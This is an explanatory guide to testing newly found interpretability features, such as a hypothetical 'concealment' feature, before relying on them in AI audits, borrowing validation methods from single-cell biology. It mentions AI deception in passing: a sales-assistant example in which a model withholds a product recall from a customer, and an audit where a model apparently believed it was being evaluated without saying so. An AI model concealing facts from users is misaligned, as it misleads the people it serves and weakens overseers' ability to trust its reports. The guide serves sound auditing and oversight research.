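# How to validate a newly discovered internal concept before trusting it in an audit

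## What a newly found feature is, and what cell biology has to do with it

In research on the inner workings of AI models, a feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers claim stands for one concept. The concept can be ordinary, such as legal terminology, or relevant to safety, such as concealment. Automatic methods now find tens of thousands of features in a single model, and another AI model usually labels them. Until someone tests its label, a feature is only a candidate feature. This matters most in an audit, which is an examination of a model meant to support a conclusion about its behaviour, aims or safety. If the auditor relies on a feature whose label is wrong, the conclusion may well be wrong too.

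Single-cell biology has a similar problem. Its instruments measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, an algorithm sorts the cells into groups, and biologists then have to decide whether a group is a real cell type. They have learned, partly through mistakes, to distinguish real cell types from groups the algorithm split too finely, differences that arose in the laboratory, and findings that did not replicate. Their standards are a reasonable place to look for tests of features, as long as the two problems are alike in the ways the tests rely on.

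### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, usually a single token position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these lists hold rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to a human reader. If each number is treated as a coordinate, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is typically a direction in that space, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the feature's concept is supposed to be present.

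The obvious approach would be to read the coordinates one at a time. The superposition hypothesis explains why that might fail. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at once. In symbols, an activation $x$ is a sum of feature directions $f_j$, each multiplied by a strength $a_j$ that is zero for most of them:

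$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Suppose a tiny model's activations have only two coordinates, but the model represents three concepts: French, recipes and apologies. The concepts can't each have their own axis, but their directions can be spread evenly around a circle, with French at $(1, 0)$, recipes at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and apologies at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A text with the French concept at strength 2 gives the activation $(2, 0)$, and one with the recipe concept at strength 2 gives $(-1, 1.73)$. An observer can learn little from the first coordinate alone, because all three concepts change it.

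A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of that list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. The encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths $z$, one per dictionary entry, and the decoder adds the directions back together at those strengths:

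$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}z + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and the columns of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions. In the toy model, the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each of the three directions, and the offsets are zero. For the French text $(2, 0)$, the measurements are 2, −1 and −1. After ReLU, $z = (2, 0, 0)$, so the decoder returns twice the French direction, which is the original activation.

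Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the strengths in $z$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the use of many entries is penalized. For the French text, the error is zero and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A French recipe, with both concepts at strength 1, has the activation $(0.5, 0.87)$. The encoder gives $z = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the rebuilt activation is only half as long as it should be, which gives an error of 0.25. When too many directions share a few dimensions, they interfere with one another, so the method depends on few concepts being active together.

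Real dictionaries are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 131,072 for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Both have 32 entries for every number in the activation. Between 80 and 320 entries were active at a time, depending on the setting. The researcher chooses the dictionary size before training, and the loss has no term for concepts, labels or meaning. TopK variants drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

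Some researchers dispute that models need untangling in this way. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates from preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool. The dispute has limited bearing on validation, because a labelled neuron is also a candidate feature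 and its label needs the same evidence.

### How a candidate gets its name, and why an auditor would want it

A dictionary entry starts out as a number in a list, with no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the entry is most active, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives an example in which the describing model labels passages about childhood memories, a deep appreciation for science and the rewards of a career as "Personal experiences or opinions". According to the survey, the label changes with the prompt and the choice of describing model, tends to be too broad, and can reflect only what the text collection contains. In an early trial on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a second model predicted each neuron's activity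 from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. A low score does not prove that a description is bad, because some of the error may come from the predicting model, but these results give little reason to trust an untested description.

Strong examples also show only the top of a feature's activation range. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who saw only the passages that activate it most strongly would give it too narrow a name.

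Auditors still have good reason to want such labels. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour at Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that outputs and written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models do more of their work without putting it into words. For example, when a model leaves a fact out of its answer, a trustworthy feature for concealment could show whether the model concealed the fact or never retrieved it, which the text alone may not reveal. Auditors already use similar internal evidence. In the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method that translates activations into sentences, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They corroborated these findings with independent methods, and candidate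 features need the same corroboration.

### From tissue to cell types

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of many individual cells. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so a count of RNA molecules, gene by gene, gives a rough picture of what a cell is doing. Laboratory workers first separate the tissue into single cells. *The heterocellular heart*, a review of the cell types of the heart, *The heterocellular heart*

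 describes the steps that follow: the RNA becomes DNA copies, each copy receives a short barcode that identifies its cell, and a machine amplifies and reads the copies. The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. *Identifying cell states in single-cell RNA-seq data at statistically maximal resolution* puts the number of human genes at around 20,000, so each cell becomes a point in a space of about 20,000 dimensions.

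The table is mostly zeros, and its other entries are small. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) examined four sets of tissue samples, in which about two thirds of the nonzero counts were single molecules. The table also doesn't contain cell types. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics of such analyses, stresses that scientists do not know the types beforehand and estimate them by clustering the rows. Analysts typically select the genes that vary most, compress the data to fewer dimensions, and run a clustering algorithm on the compressed data, according to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters.

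The number of clusters depends on a setting called the resolution. In *An in vivo and in vitro spatiotemporal profile of human midbrain development*, a high-resolution clustering gave 24 clusters. The researchers compared each cluster's distinctive genes with a curated list of markers, genes whose activity identifies a known cell type, and could confidently name 23 of the clusters. They also sorted the same cells into ten broad categories, such as neurons and astrocytes, using a low-resolution clustering as a guide. Both divisions are useful, but both numbers depend partly on how finely the researchers chose to divide the cells.

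A cell type is a kind of cell that biologists recognise from evidence beyond a single clustering. *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data* describes how biologists first relied on a cell's shape under the microscope, then on its function, and later on the proteins on its surface. Tan and colleagues give the example of the alveolar type 2 cell of the lung, which is identified by its location, shape and function as well as its gene activity. It sits in the lining of the air sacs, is roughly cuboidal with short projections on its free surface, and uses an organelle called the lamellar body to secrete and recycle surfactant, the fluid that coats the sacs. Genes such as *NAPSA* and *ABCA3* mark these cells in sequencing data, and both genes have recorded links to surfactant or to the lamellar body.

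A cluster can form for many other reasons. Lin and Yu (2026), in *From Cluster to Claim*, list the cell's stage in its division cycle, stress from separating the tissue, the mix of samples, differences between batches, and stray RNA from other cells. They describe a cluster rich in viral RNA that looks like a population of infected cells. If the same signal appears in uninfected controls, contamination is the more cautious reading. They therefore treat a cluster's name as an inference that needs support from markers, reference data, controls and, where possible, a different kind of measurement, such as protein levels.

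Biologists have not settled what a type is, either. Some merge or split clusters until they fit the classical types, while others prioritize types defined by gene activity, especially in the brain, where the classical picture was always incomplete. *The Human Cell Atlas* proposes to reserve "type" for the stable features of a cell's identity, such as being a liver cell, and to call passing conditions "states", such as an immune cell's response to a chemical signal. Some researchers doubt that gene activity falls into discrete groups at all. Cell biology therefore offers much more help with testing claims about kinds than with defining what a kind is.

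### The correspondence and its limits

The table pairs the parts of the two problems. The pairing is an inference from the literature of both fields, and neither field has adopted it as a standard.

| Single-cell biology | AI model | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Token position | The unit of measurement, one row of the data |
| Gene count | Activation coordinate | One number in that row |
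| Cluster | Feature | A pattern that an algorithm finds across many rows and that then gets a name |
| Clustering resolution | Dictionary size | The analyst's choice of how finely to divide the data |
| Donor or laboratory | Model or training run | A separate source in which a real finding should appear again |
| Batch | Text source | A circumstance of collection that can pass for a real difference |

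Clustering usually puts each cell into exactly one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder activates many dictionary entries at once. In the dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, dozens or hundreds of entries are active at one token position, each at its own strength. A token position therefore has no single type, and a test of whether groups separate cleanly must be adapted before it can apply to features. Cells resemble token positions somewhat more than clustering suggests. Yau (2026), in *Untangling biological complexity*, points out that sequencing takes a snapshot of a cell in which many processes run simultaneously. A feature is arguably more like a set of genes that work together in several cell types, such as the genes for cell division, than like a cluster.

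The columns of the data also differ. A given gene is the same gene in every donor, so two laboratories can compare their counts directly. The hundredth coordinate of one language model has no particular relation to the hundredth coordinate of another that started from different random weights. To repeat a finding in a second model, researchers first have to establish which of that model's features, if any, corresponds to the original one.

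A more serious difference is that a newly found feature may not exist in the model. A cell exists whether or not anyone clusters it, so a biologist who doubts a cluster of supposed alveolar type 2 cells can return to the tissue and look for lamellar bodies under an electron microscope. Activations also exist apart from the analysis, but a dictionary direction may be a product of the SAE and correspond to nothing the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real data, the rebuilt activations accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most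 frequent ones. TopK recovered 43%, and nearly all of them when the directions were equally frequent. Real activations may behave differently, but the experiment shows that rebuilding activations well does not prove that the dictionary is right.

The toy model shows one way this can happen. If French and recipes always occurred together at equal strength, a single entry pointing halfway between them would rebuild those activations perfectly and incur half the sparsity penalty of two separate entries. The loss would therefore be lower for the blend, even though the model has a direction for each.

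An auditor can ask for cleaner evidence about what a feature does than a biologist can usually obtain about a gene. Sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell with and without a change to one gene and have to compare different cells instead. With a model, a researcher can run the same text twice and change only one feature in the second run, either by removing its contribution (ablation) or by adding to it (steering).

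### Sparse autoencoders on models of cells

Researchers now train SAEs on neural networks that process single-cell data. These networks, called single-cell foundation models, resemble language models. As *Single-cell foundation models* explains, they turn a cell's gene activity into a set of gene tokens, so each token position is one gene within one cell. Geneformer, one of the best known, ranks the genes in each cell and learns to predict hidden ones, while scGPT also takes in how active each gene is, according to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*. These models are appealing for testing interpretability methods because several databases record which genes work together, providing an approximate answer key that is missing for the concepts a language model ought to contain.

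*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) starts with simulated data whose underlying variables are known, then moves to pretrained single-cell models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features from scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer carry both biological and technical signals, so a feature found by a sparse autoencoder can reflect how a lab processed the cells rather than their biology.

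The largest catalogue comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of two models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest activity and looked for overlap with known gene groups in five databases, much like naming a language feature from its top passages. Depending on the model and layer, 29–59% of the features matched at least one known group.

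He then ran a harder test of the Geneformer features, using data from cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. Of 100 such genes, 48 produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the features captured this control, turning down a factor should have changed the features associated with the genes it regulates. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised that to 5. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the test probably missed some true matches, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the result. Kendiukhov concludes that the features reflect which genes tend to be active together, but very little of which genes control which others.

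Even matches with known gene groups need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues used matched controls and found that dictionary readouts from such models can reflect how deeply a cell was sequenced or how common a gene is in the data.

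## Writing down the claim and setting aside data to test it

A candidate feature usually comes with a short label, which can stand for several claims that need different evidence. "Concealment" might mean that the feature is active in texts about secrets, that it is active when the model itself withholds something, or that it helps to cause the withholding. An auditor who hasn't chosen among these can't say which result would count against the feature, and may drift towards whichever claim the results support. The auditor therefore starts by writing down the claim, then sets aside text that won't be used to find or name the feature.

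### Matching the wording to the evidence

Lin and Yu propose distinguishing three kinds of statement about single-cell data. An observation describes a pattern in the data, such as a cluster. An inference gives the pattern a provisional biological meaning, such as a cell type. A claim goes further, usually to cause or function. For example, high activity of the genes *CD68* and *ITGAM*, together with other markers, can support the inference that a cluster consists of myeloid cells, a family of immune cells. Calling the same cells "activated macrophages" takes more evidence, because macrophages activate differently in different circumstances.

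They add an evidence ladder with three levels and suggest verbs for each. Clusters and lists of active genes alone are descriptive evidence, which justifies "detected", "enriched" or "associated with". Markers, controls and agreement across datasets raise a result to the interpretive level, which supports "suggests", "is consistent with" and "may represent". The mechanistic level, with verbs such as "drives", "mediates" and "is required for", needs experiments that test cause directly, for example by switching off a gene and measuring what happens. Some studies, such as drug tests on cells outside the body, fall in between because they can make a mechanism more plausible without showing that it operates in the patient.

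Lin and Yu don't discuss features in AI models, so applying their ladder to features is an inference. A hypothetical candidate might be labeled "this feature represents the model concealing information from the user". The auditor first needs to define concealment. Under one workable definition, a reply counts as concealment if the model has a fact, the user's question calls for it, and the model neither gives it nor admits to holding something back. For example, a model working as a sales assistant might have a document in its prompt stating that the manufacturer has recalled a heater. A customer asks whether the heater has any known problems, and the model replies only that the heater is efficient and quiet. The auditor can check that the model has the fact by asking for it directly in a separate run.

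| Level | Version of the claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | In these 400 replies, the feature was more active when the model concealed a fact than when it disclosed one | Activations from those replies, and a written rule for what counts as concealment |
| Interpretive | The feature's activity suggests that the model is concealing something | The same difference in new replies, and comparisons with cases where the model doesn't know the fact, refuses openly or is writing a story about secrets |
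| Mechanistic | The feature contributes to concealment in this model | Ablation and steering that change concealment more than other behaviour, and more than the same changes to comparison features do |

All three versions leave out the verb "represents". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place it on the top rung of a different ladder, taken from research on causality. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what the model would have done on one particular input if its activations had been different. They also place claims of necessity and uniqueness on the top rung. One of their examples of top-rung wording, "This feature represents the concept of deception", is very close to the invented candidate. Ablation is middle-rung evidence. It can show that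 removing the feature changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but other parts of the model might be able to do the same job. "Contributes to" is therefore a safer verb than "is required for", even after a successful ablation.

Interpretability papers often seem to claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues scored 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the method could support, or 47% if they didn't count phrases that may be mere convention. These figures are rough because a language model did the main coding under human oversight, and when seven models repeated it, their agreement on the strength of the wording fell short of the level set beforehand. The meaning of the verbs is also unsettled. The coding guide puts "encodes" in the strongest category of claim, while the same team's checklist for researchers gives it as an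 example of association. An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by writing down what was measured instead of using a verb like "encodes".

Hedging is a weaker remedy. Lin and Yu allow "may represent" at the interpretive level, but Joshi and colleagues scored "may encode" the same as "encodes" because someone skimming the abstract could miss the qualification. The stricter rule suits an audit better, since the people who act on its conclusion may read only the summary.

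Lin and Yu also warn that fluent text from language models can make a list of genes look more like a mechanism than the evidence warrants. They use the term "logical collapse" for the point at which the writing stops treating an inference as conditional. This can happen as soon as a feature is labeled, because a language model usually writes the label. Given twenty evasive replies, the labeling model might write that the feature "represents the model's intention to hide information from the user". Twenty replies can't establish an intention or show what the feature does outside the sample. The auditor should rewrite such a label at the descriptive level before testing it.

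### Why the data that suggested a group cannot confirm it

Double dipping means using the same data to find a group and to test whether the group is real. In single-cell work, for example, the analyst clusters the cells and then tests whether the clusters differ in gene activity. But the algorithm grouped similar cells together, so the clusters will differ even if all the cells are of one kind. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes that classical tests require the analyst to choose a hypothesis before looking at the data.

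A calculation with a single gene shows how large the error can be. Suppose that the gene's activity in 200 cells follows one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there is only one group. The analyst splits the cells at the middle into a "low" half and a "high" half of 100 cells each. On a bell curve, the upper half has an average of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the lower half has an average of −0.80. The halves therefore differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. Each half also covers only one side of the curve, so its own standard deviation is smaller than 1, at $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60$. The t-statistic divides the difference between the averages by the standard error of that difference:

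$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.60^2}{100} + \dfrac{0.60^2}{100}}} \approx \frac{1.60}{0.085} \approx 19$$

If the analyst had assigned the cells to two groups without looking at the gene, t would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. A value of 19 would then be strong evidence of a real difference, with a p-value far below one in a trillion. Here it shows only that the analyst used the gene to split the cells. More data makes the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the number of cells and would be about 37 with 800 cells.

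The same thing happens with real cells. Chen and Witten (2023), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, took 1,000 cells that an earlier study had classified as memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, and used a standard algorithm to divide them into five clusters. An ordinary test found a difference between every pair of clusters, with all ten p-values below $10^{-10}$. Seurat, a widely used program for single-cell analysis, runs tests of this kind and attaches a note advising users to interpret the p-values cautiously.

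Selective inference corrects the test for the fact that the analyst used the data to choose the groups. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed a version for clusters. An ordinary p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one, $d$, between two groups fixed in advance that have the same true average. Their version counts only datasets in which the algorithm would have produced the same groups:

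$$p = \Pr\left(D \ge d \mid \text{the algorithm returns these groups}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the difference that would arise by chance. In the example with 200 cells, repeating the whole procedure, including the split, on new draws from the same bell curve will mostly give a t-statistic between 17 and 21, so 19 is ordinary.

When Chen and Witten applied their own version of this correction to the memory T cells, the ten p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.43, and only three were below 0.05. Those three may be false alarms, or the cells may contain some real subgroups. A test that rarely finds anything would also have produced large p-values, so they also ran their test on a mixture of five known cell types. It found a difference between every pair of clusters, with no p-value above 0.0004.

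Clustering half of the cells and running the test on the other half does not work either, as Gao and colleagues explain. Suppose the analyst clusters 100 cells and finds a cut near zero. Before testing the other 100, the analyst has to assign each of them to a group, and can only do so using the gene activity that the test will compare. Cells above the cut go into the "high" group and the rest into the "low" group. The two groups again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and t is about 13, lower than before only because there are fewer cells.

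*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) describes a different way to divide the data, called count splitting. It randomly divides the molecules counted in each cell between two tables, so every cell appears in both. The analyst clusters the cells with one table and tests the clusters with the other. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the two tables are independent, so the noise that shaped the clusters does not reappear in the test. In a simulation with 1,000 datasets of 200 cells from one population, count splitting kept false positives at the intended rate. The test from Gao and colleagues did not, because it assumes bell-curve noise and the data were log-transformed counts. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) instead adds randomness to the clustering itself. *False Discovery Rate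 Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) mentions methods, inspired by a technique called knockoffs, that compare the result with artificial data.

Double dipping can mislead even when the groups are real. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) simulated two real groups that differed in only two of ten correlated measurements. After clustering, ordinary tests too often gave false positives for the other eight. A biologist relying on such tests would be right that there are two kinds of cell but wrong about what distinguishes them. Similarly, an auditor can find a real feature and give it the wrong name.

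### Three sets of text for three jobs

There are two ways to double-dip with a feature, which means testing a claim on the same data that suggested it. The first is through a dictionary search. Suppose an auditor has a few hundred replies, knows which ones conceal a fact, and picks the dictionary entry whose activity best separates them from the rest. Even if none of the 73,728 entries in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary had anything to do with concealment, the best one would typically score more than 4 standard errors above zero, assuming the scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve. An entry chosen in advance would score that high by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

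The other occurs when a language model labels the entry. If the auditor checks the label against the same passages the language model used to write it, a good match shows only that the language model can summarize.

New text solves both problems, although splitting the cells did not solve the clustering problem. The auditor can decide from the scenario and the reply alone whether a new reply conceals something, before checking whether the feature was active. An entry that the search selected by luck will probably lose its advantage on new text. The test works only if the labels are independent of the feature. If the auditor sorts the new replies by whether the feature is active and then tests whether their activations differ, the test is circular again. New text also can't show that the direction belongs to the model rather than being a product of the autoencoder, because the same dictionary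 processes the new text.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) is a precedent for dividing the data in three. It trained sparse autoencoders on small language models with 60% of the data, used another 20% to work out what the features meant, and tested interventions on the remaining 20%. In those tests, ablation supported fewer than half of the meanings it could evaluate.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, went further. They studied a model that estimates where neutrinos came from, using data from the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice, and divided a million detector events into five sets:

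| Share of the data | Use |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the autoencoder |
| 10% | Checking how well it rebuilds activations, and choosing its settings |
| 7% | Finding candidate features |
| 6% | Testing what the candidates stand for |
| 2% | Testing what happens when they change |

The separate set for choosing settings prevents a less obvious form of double dipping. A researcher who tries several dictionary sizes and keeps the one with the most convincing concealment feature has already used the label to choose the dictionary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose their settings without concept labels, using measures such as reconstruction quality and the number of entries that never became active. They also used different terms for candidate, validated and causal features, which mattered because removing validated features barely changed the model's estimate of direction.

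In practice, testing the concealment candidate requires at least three sets of text. The training text can be a large amount of ordinary text. The naming text contains scenarios with and without concealment, which the auditor uses to find the entry, write the label and choose a threshold. The test text contains new scenarios that the auditor doesn't look at until the plan is final. If auditors use someone else's dictionary, they may not know exactly what text it was trained on, so writing new scenarios is the best protection against testing on training text.

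The auditor should divide the material by scenario, because neighbouring tokens in one reply share almost all of their context. Splitting them between the naming text and the test text would put near-copies in both sets. Splitting ten rewordings of the heater story would cause the same problem. A language model can write test scenarios quickly, but if its instructions include the passages that suggested the label, the scenarios will probably resemble those passages.

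### Fixing the test before seeing the results

Even with separate text, an auditor who is free to adjust the test after seeing the results can often find a threshold, comparison and measure of success that make a weak feature look good. Preregistration removes that freedom because researchers write down and date the hypothesis, the test and the standard for success before they look at the test data.

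The plan for the concealment candidate might contain the following. The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how serious a missed case or a false alarm would be.

- **Threshold:** the activation that only 1% of honest replies in the naming text exceed.
- **Standard for success:** on the test text, the feature exceeds the threshold in at least 70% of concealing replies and at most 2% of honest ones.
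- **Comparison features:** twenty other dictionary entries that are active about as often, with thresholds chosen in the same way. The candidate has to beat all of them.
- **Failure condition:** if the feature exceeds the threshold about as often when the model openly refuses to answer, the auditor withdraws the concealment label.
- **Void condition:** if the model conceals something in fewer than 50 test replies, the result counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

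Several recent studies of model internals have done this. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) investigated where language models go wrong when they write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the standards for success, recorded those choices in version control, and then ran the causal tests on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

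*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes a sealed evaluation set that the researchers ran once. Their plan listed thirteen conditions that would void the test and specified in advance what they could claim from each possible outcome. They had chosen their settings on development data, which they call "legitimate" but "not blind". The ledger in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists failed predictions separately from those the researchers could not score, and reports that two of the seven results registered as refutations occurred. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds outcomes below the original decision rules and leaves the rules unedited, even where the researchers concluded that they had not shown the harm they were looking for. These studies make a good case that preregistration is practical in this field, but they don't measure whether it makes findings more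 reliable.

A plan should also state the auditor's assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good test score can show that something changed after an intervention without showing that the proposed mechanism explains the change. They ask researchers to list their assumptions and, for each, to test it, show how the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. An ablation test of the concealment candidate, for instance, assumes that removing the feature removes the model's information about concealment. If a simple classifier could still detect concealment from the remaining activations, that assumption would be in doubt.

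For an auditor in a hurry, holding back data is probably harder than writing the plan, because clear examples of concealment are likely to be scarce. An auditor who has 250 examples and reserves 20% has only 50 for the test. If the feature detects 80% of cases, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 69% and 91%. The auditor also can't repair the test after opening the test text. If a better threshold becomes obvious at that point, trying it properly requires new scenarios, and there may be no time to write them before the model's release. When time is very short, the auditor can keep most of the benefit by writing a dated page with the claim, one main test, its threshold, the comparison features and the failure condition, and by sealing a small set of scenarios for the test.

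Exploratory work does not need this much protection, as long as the auditor reports it as exploratory. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage it, and Lin and Yu consider generating hypotheses one of the main strengths of single-cell data. An untested feature can be a good lead. Suppose the auditor checks the reply about the heater because the feature was active on it. The prompt contains the recall notice, the model states the recall when asked directly, and the reply leaves it out. That finding rests on the prompt and the two replies, so it would stand even if the feature's label were wrong. But if the auditor wants to report that the feature stayed inactive through 10,000 replies and that the model therefore conceals nothing, the label has to pass its tests first, because that conclusion depends entirely on it.

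## Testing the method on candidates known to be meaningless

An auditor can use null candidates to find out how hard a test is to pass. A null candidate is a deliberately meaningless feature or cluster that goes through the same search, labelling and scoring as a real one. New text and a fixed plan stop the auditor from fitting the test to the candidate, but they don't measure the test's difficulty.

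Suppose half of an auditor's candidates are good, and the test accepts 90% of the good ones. If it also accepts 80% of the meaningless ones, a candidate that passes has a 53% chance of being good, barely above the 50% chance it had before the test. If the test accepts only 5% of the meaningless ones, the chance is 95%. The candidate's score and description could be identical in both cases, so a convincing description is weak evidence until the auditor knows how often the same procedure produces one for meaningless candidates.

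### Artificial cells with no types

*ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of check to marker genes. It generates a second, artificial table with the same genes and number of cells as the real one. A simulator copies each gene's average, variability and correlations with other genes, but draws all the cells from a single population. The analyst then runs the same clustering and test on both tables, and subtracts each gene's artificial score from its real score. For genes that don't distinguish cell types, the differences should scatter evenly around zero. The method therefore uses the number of large negative differences to estimate how many large positive ones are flukes, and sets its cutoff accordingly.

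The earlier example of 200 cells from one bell curve shows why this works. Splitting the cells at the middle gave a t-statistic of about 19. An artificial gene with the same average and spread also gives about 19, so the difference is close to zero and the gene fails. Now suppose there are two real types, with averages of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1 within each type. The real t-statistic rises to about 42. The artificial gene has the same overall spread but only one population, and because t doesn't depend on scale, its value is still about 19. (ClusterDE normally uses the logarithm of the p-value instead of t, but the logic is the same.)

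Song and colleagues tried ClusterDE on five datasets of pure cell lines, which contain no separate cell types. Standard analysis with Seurat found thousands of false markers. ClusterDE found none in 22 of 25 combinations of dataset and statistical test. It also recovered known markers of two kinds of monocyte, a type of white blood cell, so it wasn't rejecting every candidate. Count splitting, which had performed well in its own simulation, also found thousands of false markers. Song and colleagues attribute this to correlations between genes, which that simulation left out.

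The null data therefore have to resemble the real data in everything except the property being tested. When Song and colleagues instead shuffled each gene separately across cells, they kept its average and variability but destroyed its correlations with other genes, and the method controlled errors less well.

DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues use fake genes to choose the number of clusters. They introduced their method as callback in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* and renamed it recall in *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing* (2025). For every real gene, the method adds a fake one with a similar distribution of counts but no connection to any cell type. The analyst clusters the cells using both real and fake genes, then compares each pair of clusters. If the real genes don't distinguish some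 pair clearly better than the fake ones do, the algorithm starts again with fewer clusters.

In a simulation with one true cell type, Seurat's default settings produced four clusters and callback produced one. DenAdel and colleagues also compared callback with two rival methods on 20 mouse tissues. By a standard measure of agreement, callback matched the hand-curated cell types best in 17 of them. Its fake genes don't preserve correlations, though, and Song and colleagues found that preserving them was important for a different task, so the best null probably depends on the test. DenAdel and colleagues also warn that batch effects can distort their method's results. Comparing real genes with fake ones can show that a division is stronger than chance would produce, but not whether its cause is biological.

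### A model that has learned nothing

The closest equivalent for a language model is a copy with random weights. It has learned nothing about concealment, so any feature in it must come from the text, the model's architecture or the sparse autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three random versions of the models: one as it was before training, one with new random weights that had the same average and variance as the trained ones, and one like the second except that it kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent tokens inside the model).

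For each dictionary, another language model described 100 randomly chosen features from passages that activated them. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge which marks showed where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the trained versions had more of an advantage in the smaller ones. Scores were close to chance in a further control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared. The scoring method could therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it couldn't reliably detect a lack of learning.

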